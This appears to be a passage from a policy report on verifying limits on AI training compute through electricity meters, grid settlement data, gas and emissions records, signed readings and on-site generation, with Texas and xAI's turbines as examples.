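ERCOT publishes its *UFE Analysis Reports*, which cover unaccounted-for energy, by 30 April each year, in a series that begins with 2002. They give the total in MWh, in dollars and as a percentage of load, and note any factors that may have contributed. Anyone checking them would look for a lasting change of about 0.23 percentage points and would also have to allow for errors in the loss estimates. ERCOT adjusts all load for transmission losses with a single average factor for the whole grid, so unaccounted-for energy would not be zero even if every meter were perfect.

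A state might not need to hide the whole load. The table assumes, for illustration, that a verifier can judge a substation's balance to within 2 MW, a utility's losses to within half a percentage point, and ERCOT's total to within 0.1 percent. The last column shows how much computation the load hidden within each margin could power in a year, at the earlier rate of 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per MWh.

| Boundary | Average flow | Share that 130 MW represents | Assumed blind spot | Computation that fits in it |
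|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 181 MW | 72% | 2 MW | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Utility | 5,000 MW | 2.6% | 25 MW | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| ERCOT | 55,700 MW | 0.23% | 56 MW | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

Even the substation balance would not reveal a run of 10^25 FLOP if the operator spread it over most of a year. The balance for the whole grid would not reveal a run that exceeded every proposed ceiling except the highest.

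Local balances are therefore far better evidence, but ERCOT settles its whole grid as one zone. Its rules allow a committee to set up a task force on unaccounted-for energy and to define smaller analysis zones. Before using these zones for settlement, the committee would have to consider the cost, including any revenue-quality meters they would need. Each of those meters would measure a flow that nobody needs to bill, which would make it both expensive and useful to a verifier. ERCOT also posts a monthly report, available only to market participants, that gives each wires company's load in 15-minute intervals. These loads are already intermediate totals, but a verifier would have to compare each one with the power entering that company's network.

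### When official figures were false

There is little public evidence of a state falsifying a single site's electricity records, but a successful case would not be public. The closest thing to a large body of evidence comes from the long debate over China's economic statistics, in which economists used energy data to check the government's figures.

*China's Economic Data* (Owyang and Shell, 2017) reviews the economist Thomas Rawski's argument. Rawski noticed that official GDP grew 24.7 percent between 1997 and 2000 while energy consumption fell 12.8 percent. These figures imply that China's energy use per unit of output fell 30 percent in three years. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had all used much more energy during comparable periods of growth, as had China a decade earlier. Rawski concluded that the economy had really grown by between 0.4 and 11.4 percent over a slightly longer period.

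Wasil and colleagues offered this comparison as a precedent for energy monitoring. But Owyang and Shell themselves conclude that accusations of intentional falsification are "likely misplaced", and that China's economy was changing too fast for its statisticians to measure well. They think growth was probably overstated during the move to a market economy. They also point out that energy use can fall because of better efficiency or a shift from industry to services. A verifier faces the same objection if a data center's energy use falls after it replaces its chips.

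The energy figures were doubtful too. In the late 1990s Beijing ordered many small coal mines to close, but some kept mining without reporting it, and the statistics bureau later raised its figures for coal use. At least part of the reported fall in energy use that made the GDP figures look false was probably an error in the energy data.

Electricity became a popular yardstick after 2007, when Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly called GDP figures "man-made" and told American diplomats that he watched electricity, rail cargo and bank loans instead. Flanagan objects in a blog post, *The "Li Keqiang" Index*, that these three numbers also come from Beijing and could be manipulated. The objection is fair, though the source is slight. Radio Free Asia's *China's Energy Claims Add to GDP Doubts* raises a similar problem with energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. Beijing computes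 it from consumption estimates and official GDP, and converts every fuel into coal equivalent by its own formulas. Reported efficiency gains were about 5 percent in both 2015 and 2016, although electricity use varied a good deal.

Other economists found the official figures more credible. Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel fitted an index of Li's three indicators to GDP growth from 2000 to 2009, and found that it predicted official growth through 2012 quite well. Econbrowser's *Is growth really collapsing?* quotes their finding that the 2012 figures also agreed with trade volumes reported by non-Chinese sources, which is a better check because the data came from abroad. A neighbouring country's interconnector readings would provide the same kind of check for electricity.

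However, Owyang and Shell note that matching growth rates would not reveal a reported level that had been too high for years. Similarly, they would not reveal a scaling factor that had been wrong since a data center opened.

Satellite measurements of light at night do not rely on Chinese sources. Owyang and Shell describe a study of 188 countries that used these measurements to estimate that China's economy grew 57 percent from 1992 to 2006, compared with a reported figure of about 122 percent. Only Myanmar had a larger gap between estimated and reported growth. But India's gap was 39 percentage points, so a large gap does not prove fraud, and night lights are a rough measure of an economy.

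Lau (2018), in *Are Chinese Economic Statistics Reliable?*, reports that Inner Mongolia, Liaoning province and the Binhai district of Tianjin had recently admitted to overstating their economic data. Local leaders have a motive to do this because their promotion can depend on how well their region's economy performs, according to Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice*. The national statistics bureau knew that local figures were overstated and corrected for it. In 2015 its figure for national GDP was about 7 percent below the sum of the provinces' figures.

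In these cases the provinces were deceiving the central government. A province that wanted to keep a lucrative data center might likewise hide it from both the central government and foreign inspectors, and the national grid company would then act as a check on the province rather than help it. The provinces also had trouble stopping. Owyang and Shell explain that a leader who has inflated one year's output must report unusually low growth the next year to get back to the true figure. A utility that has understated a site's load has a similar problem when it stops, because the site then appears to grow overnight.

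### Lying at the time and lying later

A state that plans a forbidden run can falsify the records as the run proceeds, which leaves no old, true copies to contradict the false ones. But it must decide to cheat before the run starts. For a 90-day run, it must also keep 8,640 quarter-hour readings consistent with the control room, the power stations and the bills, and the people involved must keep quiet.

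A state that rewrites the records three years later doesn't have to plan ahead, because it can wait to see whether anyone becomes suspicious and which site they ask about. By then, however, the retailer has billed the customer using the true figures, the customer has paid, and ERCOT has used the same figures to settle the market. Each organization also has backups, perhaps with a contractor in another country.

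The meter's running total can expose a rewritten archive. If someone removes a 281 GWh run from the database, the archived readings since the meter's installation will add up to 281 GWh less than the total on its display. An inspector could find a discrepancy from 2026 by reading the display in 2029, long after the meter had overwritten the readings from that period. This works only if the same meter is still in place, nobody has reset it, and the inspector allows for the counter returning to zero when it runs out of digits.

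Published totals can also help reveal falsified records. Even ERCOT's annual figure for unaccounted-for energy, which is far too noisy to reveal a hidden site, is useful here because the noise does not matter when a verifier compares two versions of the same figure. If the 2026 total was calculated from the true readings and someone later deleted 281,000 MWh from one customer's account, a recalculation would differ from the published total by about that amount plus the associated losses. Outsiders would have downloaded the original report years before. The recalculation would need every customer's data, which no state is likely to hand over, so checking a wires company's monthly totals is more practical. Fewer people read those, but each market participant that downloaded them has a copy that the state would have to find.

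Records made before any agreement are safer evidence than later ones, whether the concern is falsification by a state or by an operator. A state probably did not forge its 2024 records at the time, but it could still alter them now.

### Signed readings and copies abroad

An agreement could make it much harder to rewrite records later, at little cost, for example by requiring meters to sign their readings. The meter holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a short code from each reading, its time and the meter's identity. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but nobody can produce a valid code for a different reading without the private key. If each code also depends on the one before it, anyone checking the codes can detect a missing reading.

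Signed meter readings are already in everyday use. German calibration law has led operators of public charging points for electric cars to provide them so that drivers can check their bills. A 64-byte signature on every quarter-hour reading would add 2.2 megabytes of data per meter each year.

A signature shows that a reading came from a certain meter and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reading was right. If the scaling factor is wrong or some of the power bypasses the meter, the meter will sign a false number, and the signature will make it look more trustworthy. The host state may also have had the private key from the start, if one of its companies made the meter or its utility programmed it. The verifier would want to generate the key itself or have both sides supervise how it is generated.

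The other way is to store a copy abroad soon after the readings are taken. A state that objects to disclosing its data centers' load curves could deposit a hash instead, a 32-byte value computed from the data that changes completely if any digit changes. One hash a day for each site takes up less than 12 kilobytes a year. In a dispute, the state releases the readings for the days in question, and the verifier checks that they produce the same hashes.

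A steady load has few plausible values, so a foreign agency could work out the readings from their hash by trying each value until one matched. To prevent this, the utility should append a long random number to each day's readings before it computes the hash, and reveal the number only with the readings. The utility must not lose the number, because without it the state could not prove that the readings match the hash.

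Deposits cannot stop a state from falsifying its records from the first day, but they force it to commit to a false version that day, before it knows what the verifier will later learn from a defector, a satellite or a neighbour's meter. Deposits have to be frequent to have this effect, because a yearly one would give the state up to 12 months to alter the records before depositing them.

The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because it often shares instruments with the states and operators it inspects. It cannot install its own scales and cameras in every plant, and operators do not want duplicates. It generally uses shared equipment only when it can still reach its own conclusions. To do so, it must authenticate the data, which means showing that they came from the right sensor and that nobody altered them on the way. Inspectors test an operator's scales with weights of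 known mass. The agency's newer surveillance cameras sign their images inside a housing that reveals tampering, so the images can pass through the operator's network without the agency having to trust that network. Inspectors also put seals on equipment. For decades, they sent a common type of metal seal back to Vienna, where staff compared its unique internal markings with a record made before use.

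Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, has worked with European partners on the Enhanced Data Authentication System, which fits electricity meters even better. It copies the signal from an operator's instrument close to the sensor, signs the copy for the inspectors, and lets the original continue to the operator. A similar device could sit between a data center's instrument transformers and the utility's revenue meter. The utility would keep billing as before, and the verifier would have its own signed record of the same current and voltage.

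The transformers would still need checking, since both records would depend on them. An inspector could compare their output with a portable reference instrument while the data center is running, then seal the terminals. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for monitoring inside data centers, and they expect that people could circumvent such systems until that work is done. A substation is a simpler place to start because it has few cables and utilities have been sealing meters there for a century.

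## What the records miss when a site generates or stores its own power

Even a sealed meter that signs its readings measures only the power that passes through it. A data center can also have behind-the-meter generation, meaning generators on its own side of the utility's meter. Its gross load (all the power it uses) then differs from its net load (the power it draws from the grid). If the 130 MW site in the earlier examples generates 100 MW with its own gas turbines, its gross load is still 130 MW, but the utility records 30 MW.

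Over 90 days, the utility's meter would record about 65 GWh and miss 216 GWh. At the earlier conversion rate, the recorded energy implies about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a verifier might conclude that the site had kept to a ceiling of 10^26 when it could have performed 3.1 × 10^26. This could happen without anyone falsifying anything. The grid operator's unaccounted-for energy would not rise, because its figures for generation and consumption both leave out the same 216 GWh.

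To find the gross load, a verifier has to calculate

gross load = grid imports − grid exports + own generation + battery discharge − battery charging

The revenue meter measures only imports and exports. Without the other terms, the verifier can misread both the total load and changes in it. The table gives examples for the same site.

| Event | Power used on site | Own generation | Utility's reading |
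|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 130 MW | 100 MW | 30 MW |
| One 25 MW turbine fails | 130 MW | 75 MW | 55 MW |
| All turbines stop for repair | 130 MW | 0 MW | 130 MW |
| Backup generators also start | 130 MW | 130 MW | 0 MW |
| Chips go idle while the turbines keep running | 20 MW | 100 MW | 80 MW exported |

Even when the chips' workload stays the same, the meter reading rises as if a training run had started when a repair stops all the turbines, and falls as if the site had shut down when the backup generators start.

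### Four ways to avoid the meter

Backup generators, usually diesel, affect the utility's record least. They run during tests and outages, so the record is right for all but a few hours a year. A permanent on-site plant runs for months at a time and may supply most of the site's power, with the grid making up the rest.

Some data centers are instead built next to an existing power station and connected on the station's side of the meter. If the station produces 1,000 MW and the data center takes 130 MW, the meter shows 870 MW flowing to the grid. The utility's record then shows slightly low output from the station and no customer. Moorty (2025) explains in *Co-Located Load & Generation in ERCOT* that developers do this mainly for speed, because the station already has a transmission line and some of the electrical equipment they need.

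A site with no grid connection leaves no utility record. Some developers start this way and connect later, so the first meter reading may come a year after the first computation. A sudden 130 MW load may only mean that the operator has switched from its own turbines to the grid.

### Two gigawatts running and many more announced

Developers of about 30 percent of new data center projects are considering generation or storage behind the meter, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory research described in T&D World's *Data Centers and Utilities*. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by the research company Cleanview, Thomas identified 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 GW of their own power. Only about 2 GW of that, at four projects, was operating. Another 36 percent of the capacity had permits, and 60 percent existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas expected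 about 3 GW to be online by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later.

The energy research firm BloombergNEF also found 2 GW operating, though it counted on-site gas plants worldwide. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) compares that with 114 GW planned as of March. By August the firm was tracking 126 GW, including some from what Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions* (2026) calls phantom projects.

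Estimates of what is under construction differ far more. Thomas's share of 1.2 percent comes to about 1.1 GW, while BloombergNEF gives 7.5 GW. Martos (2026) reports 16.9 GW in the United States for Global Energy Monitor, a group that tracks power plants. Her figure is higher partly because it includes plants that are dedicated to data centers but not behind their meters. But it leaves out American plants below 50 MW, such as a 40 MW plant that could run about 30,000 H100s.

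In early 2026, S&P Global counted 130 North American projects with planned on-site generation, and it says gas would fuel more than 80 percent of the announced capacity. A verifier trying to replace the missing electricity records will therefore mostly look for gas records.

### Counting turbines in Memphis and Southaven

About three-quarters of the operating capacity that Thomas found belongs to xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He puts the capacity of the gas turbines for its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers at 1,498 MW. At full output, the turbines could power a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 25 days, even with chips no better than H100s.

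Outsiders have had to count the turbines themselves. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* says the center, an environmental law group, obtained aerial photographs of Colossus 1 in April 2025. They showed 35 turbines, more than twice the number previously disclosed. Memphis's mayor then said only 15 were running, so the center arranged another flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 running. Accounts of the permits conflict. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* said xAI had permission for 15, while Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes more than 30 turbines as unpermitted.

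Most of the turbines for Colossus 2 stand across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An inspector who searched only the data center's grounds, or only Tennessee's permit files, would miss them. xAI said in January 2026 that it was running 27 turbines without permits and argued that it did not need any. Thermal drone footage in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) showed more than a dozen turbines running in Southaven. Mississippi's regulators maintained that turbines parked on trailers need no permit, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had just reaffirmed that they do.

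The reported number of turbines kept rising. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported 59 in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, citing emails between regulators and the company's representatives. About two weeks later, the company announced an agreement with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines in Southaven, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). The earlier figures may have been too low, or the company may have added turbines in the meantime. The company says the removal will take a year, according to Campbell (2026) in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*.

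Another 41 turbines are to stay permanently. Mississippi approved them in March, according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026). The state's permit board upheld the decision after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

An aerial photograph shows how many turbines a site has, and a thermal image shows which of them were hot during one flight. Neither shows how much power a turbine was producing, or how much it produced over a month. In July, Representative Frank Pallone wrote to Elon Musk asking for information on the turbines and the sites' power consumption, which suggests that he could not find it in public records. A lawsuit may reveal more, because American courts can order a defendant to hand over its operating logs. The NAACP, a civil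 rights organization, has sued over 27 of the Southaven turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*.

Archived satellite images are more useful than drone flights for investigating past activity, because they don't require anyone to have suspected the site at the time. Thomas used such images to review how long earlier projects had taken to build. The images can also show when generators arrived, which gives the earliest date they could have supplied power.

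Permits and contracts can also help show that a site was not running. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has agreed to supply Microsoft with computing capacity in nine stages, seven of which depend on a 400 MW on-site gas plant. Thomas reports that Nebius is struggling to get an air permit for the plant. If the operator later said that most of the site's chips had been idle in 2026, the missing plant would support the claim, unless the site had another source of power. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for another project, whose planned 2.45 GW plant would need hundreds of millions of cubic feet of gas a day, more than trucks could plausibly deliver.

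### Leaving the grid for an hour

Operators also have a financial reason to stop drawing metered grid power briefly. CNA's *US data centers slash electric bills with brief demand cuts*, a Reuters story from November 2026, reports that one hour a year without grid power can save a large Texas data center $33.4 million in transmission costs. The estimate comes from NRG Energy, a power company. The practice, called peak shaving, is legal, and market rules encourage it.

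The hour comes from the way Texas divides the cost of its transmission lines. ERCOT finds the quarter-hour with the highest total demand in each of the four months from June to September. A large customer's share of consumption in those four intervals determines its share of the cost. Moorty puts the saving at more than $50,000 a year for each megawatt that a customer avoids drawing in all four. At exactly $50,000 per megawatt, the 130 MW site would save $6.5 million, and saving $33.4 million would take a site of about 670 MW.

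Nobody knows the peak intervals in advance, so customers hire forecasters and cut their grid use on the days most likely to include one. A site might stop drawing from the grid for two hours on ten afternoons to be sure of covering all four intervals. The meter at the 130 MW site would not record 2,600 MWh of use, enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That amount would matter for the lowest proposed ceiling but make little difference for the others.

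The dips are more likely to mislead a verifier, because the quarter-hour readings can look the same whether the chips kept running on backup power, as in the Virginia outages, or the operator paused them.

The verifier can check whether each dip coincided with high demand across ERCOT's grid. A dip on a hot August afternoon is probably an innocent response to that demand, but a dip at 3 a.m. in November needs another explanation. Generator records could then show whether the chips kept running on the site's own power. If the chips stopped, that would be weak evidence that the site had been training, since inference is harder to postpone. Google has announced about a gigawatt of demand response, meaning cuts in consumption when the grid is under strain, and most of it comes from training that the company can delay or move, according to a Google executive quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A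 California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026).

### Following the gas

A generator also leaves records, but different organizations keep them, and small or isolated plants are often exempt. The table summarizes the main American records. The retention periods are general federal minimums where a rule sets one, and a permit or contract may require longer periods.

| Record | Typical resolution | Retention | Who holds it | What may be missing |
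|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator meter | Seconds to 15 minutes | Varies with registration and contract | Operator, and the grid operator for some registered plants | Unregistered and off-grid generators |
| Gas custody-transfer meter | Hourly or daily | Mostly set by contract | Gas supplier or pipeline | Gas from the operator's own wells |
| Continuous emissions monitor under the acid-rain rules | Hourly | 3 years at the plant, and longer in EPA's public database | Plant and EPA | Most new gas units of 25 MW or less, and plants that sell no power |
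| Air permit and the records it requires | Set by the permit, often monthly totals | 5 years for major sources | Plant and state regulator | Small sources, and turbines that the state exempts |
| Federal plant-level generation and fuel report | Monthly | Years of data published online | Energy Information Administration | Plants below 1 MW, and those with no grid connection |

The generator meter would be the best substitute because it measures electricity directly, but the operator usually controls it, so it has the same weakness as the meters on the server racks. The gas meter is more like the utility's revenue meter, because pipelines and suppliers bill customers from custody-transfer meters, which measure gas where it changes hands.

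To convert gas into electricity, a verifier needs the plant's heat rate, which is the fuel energy it uses to produce one kilowatt-hour. At 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour, the 130 MW site would need

130,000 kW × 24 hours × 9,000 Btu ≈ 28 billion Btu a day

A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,036 Btu, so the site would burn roughly 27 million cubic feet a day, or 2.4 billion in 90 days. The earlier run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 79 million cubic feet over three days, and daily readings could show it clearly if the site was otherwise idle. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take seven hours and could fall within a single daily reading.

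The heat rate is the main uncertainty. An efficient combined-cycle plant, which uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to run a second turbine, might need only 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, while a small, simple turbine might need 11,000. The same 27 million cubic feet could therefore supply about 106 to 180 MW. Air permits, which Thomas found more revealing than press releases, can narrow this range because they often list the turbines' models and capacities.

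A permit alone gives only a maximum. To estimate emissions from planned on-site plants, Bloomberg combined BloombergNEF's data with assumed levels of use ranging from 60 to 100 percent. For a 130 MW plant, that range corresponds to an average output of 78 to 130 MW.

Hourly emissions data would be better than either permits or daily gas readings, but the exemptions cover much of the equipment that data centers are buying. Eight turbines of about 16 MW each could supply the whole 130 MW site without any reaching the 25 MW threshold. The long wait for large turbines pushes developers toward small units. Martos found that piston engines account for 45 GW of the gas capacity in development for data centers, more than three times as much as six months earlier. Thomas lists truck-mounted generators, refurbished industrial turbines and turbines originally designed for aircraft and warships. xAI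 has installed eight converted jet engines at Southaven, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*.

The federal generation reports also exempt plants with no grid connection, which have no utility meter either. For such a site, the verifier would have to rely on the gas supplier, the air regulator and overhead images. An off-grid data center still has to shed its heat, so its cooling equipment would remain visible. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to spot this equipment at sites above about 10 MW.

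A host state could falsify fuel records, as it could falsify electricity records. It would then have to keep the records of gas deliveries, emissions and generator output consistent with each other.

### Solar, nuclear and diesel

Solar panels use no fuel, but they are hard to hide. If they produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a site needs 520 MW of panels to supply an average of 130 MW, and those panels would cover more than 10 square kilometers. A verifier can estimate their maximum output from satellite images and weather records. The panels produce nothing at night, so unless the site has a battery or another generator, its net load then equals its gross load.

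Fuel records are almost useless for a data center beside a nuclear power station, because reactors go a year or two between refuelings and normally run near full power whether or not the data center is operating. The verifier can instead subtract the power sent to the grid from the station's total output. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes each reactor's power level daily as a percentage, which gives a rough check on that output. But one percentage point on a 1,000 MW reactor is 10 MW, and warm cooling water can reduce electrical output by more than that. The subtraction could therefore reveal a 130 MW data center but not a 10 MW one. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state might put a data center inside a power plant, and this possibility is most worrying for small sites.

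Fuel deliveries are evidence of diesel generation. At the same heat rate, running the 130 MW site for one hour takes about 8,500 gallons, roughly one tanker load. Running it for 90 days would take about 2,000 loads, which neighbors would notice even if the invoices disappeared. Many emergency generators also have an hour meter that nobody can reset. Like an electricity meter's running total, it can expose a false log years later, although it records hours, not energy.

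### Batteries change the shape more than the total

A battery cannot power a long training run by itself, because it must be charged from another source, but it can remove the short-term changes in power draw that make training recognizable. S&P Global lists smoothing AI loads among five main uses of batteries at data centers, along with reducing reliance on diesel and making better use of on-site gas plants. Having a battery therefore does not suggest that a site is hiding training.

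A battery needs very little capacity to smooth out the power swings from each iteration. If 100,000 H100s produce the estimated swing of 66.7 MW, with power high for half a second and low for the next half second, the battery has to supply about 33 MW and then absorb about 33 MW. Each half-cycle moves only 4.6 kWh, about as much as a small home battery holds. If a tenth of that energy is lost, the site's average consumption rises by 1.7 MW, or 1.3 percent of 130 MW, so the utility's total increases only slightly.

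Power and wear are the difficult part. The equipment has to handle 33 MW in both directions, and a 90-day run would put it through about 7.8 million cycles. Kimpson and colleagues point out this method would not slow the training, but the operator would have to pay for the power electronics, the maintenance and the lost energy.

A somewhat larger battery could also hide interruptions that might appear in ordinary interval data. If a restart reduced the load from 130 to 20 MW for five minutes, the battery could absorb the difference of about 9 MWh and release it slowly afterward, keeping the quarter-hour readings nearly level. But when a battery replaces grid power for an hour of peak shaving, charging it takes at least the 130 MWh it supplies, so the readings show unusually high consumption before or after the dip, which they would not if the site had used a diesel generator.

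Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier place a second meter between the battery and the servers, where the power has not yet been smoothed. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the server racks, though, the meters have to be there too, so the verifier needs many more of them and much more access. The operator may have kept the battery's charging logs, but the utility will not have measured anything beyond its own meter.

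### Who has to meter the gross load

In Texas, ERCOT calls a site that combines load and generation a Private Use Network. It settles the site on its net energy, measured at the grid connection every 15 minutes. According to Moorty's slides, only the net load counts toward ERCOT's total. A site that uses 130 MW and generates 130 MW counts as zero.

Netting also happens within each interval. If the site imports 40 MW for half of a 15-minute interval and exports 40 MW for the other half, its net energy for that interval is zero. These sites have strictly tested meters that ERCOT polls itself, but an accurate reading of net energy doesn't show how much electricity the data center used.

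ERCOT may know more about the gross load than its settlement data show. If the site's generators register as full market participants, the site can sell only the capacity left over after serving its own load, and it has to send ERCOT an hourly plan for the next seven days. A verifier who knew how much the generators could produce might infer from the plan how much the data center expected to use. But the limit on sales discourages owners from registering this way. In Moorty's example, a 400 MW data center with 500 MW of backup generation could sell only 100 MW. Its owner would do better to register the generators in a category that doesn't require the plan.

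The connection file is another source. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) explains that new large customers must submit a plan listing each expected step up to peak demand and its date. The process applies to loads of 75 MW or more. Until December 2025, an interim version covered loads of 20 MW or more next to a generator, so the higher threshold removed a potentially useful record for those sites between 20 and 75 MW.

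Under Senate Bill 6, a Texas law of June 2025, a new large load can net its consumption against an existing generator only after ERCOT studies the arrangement and the Public Utility Commission approves it. *Texas And ERCOT* (Colwell, 2026) reports that the law also requires large customers to submit demand forecasts and to install equipment that lets ERCOT disconnect them in an emergency. A verifier could learn from these steps that the arrangement exists and roughly how large it is, but the settlement reading would still be net rather than gross. In May 2026 the commission was still writing its rules on net metering, so this could change.

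Cost disputes may lead to gross metering sooner than any AI agreement does. An early version of the Texas bill would have set a minimum transmission charge for data centers beside generators, based on each site's own peak. Billing on that basis requires either measuring the peak or accepting the operator's figure. Large customers have reason to resist such charges. CNA reported that Google complained to the Texas commission in August about a scenario in which it would pay about $1.4 billion over 20 years.

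Outside ERCOT, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. Colwell writes that FERC has mandated gross demand billing for ancillary services, the reserves and other support that keep a grid stable. A customer next to a generator then pays according to all the power it uses, so its gross load has to be determined. The mandate does not apply in ERCOT, which Colwell counts among Texas's advantages for developers.

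In June 2026 FERC opened a proceeding for each of six grid operators. Broadband Breakfast reports that the operators have to address how costs shift to other customers, how they study connection requests, how they treat generation built alongside a data center, and what service they offer customers that can cut demand. Their responses were due in the fall. Gross metering is not on that list by name, but it would be hard to share costs fairly with a data center beside its own generator without knowing how much power the data center uses.

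An agreement on AI could require a revenue-quality meter on every generator and battery at a declared site, with readings kept for as long as the utility keeps its own. This would be simpler than a new market rule. The verifier could then calculate the site's gross load for any past quarter-hour, provided the operator had declared all of its generators.
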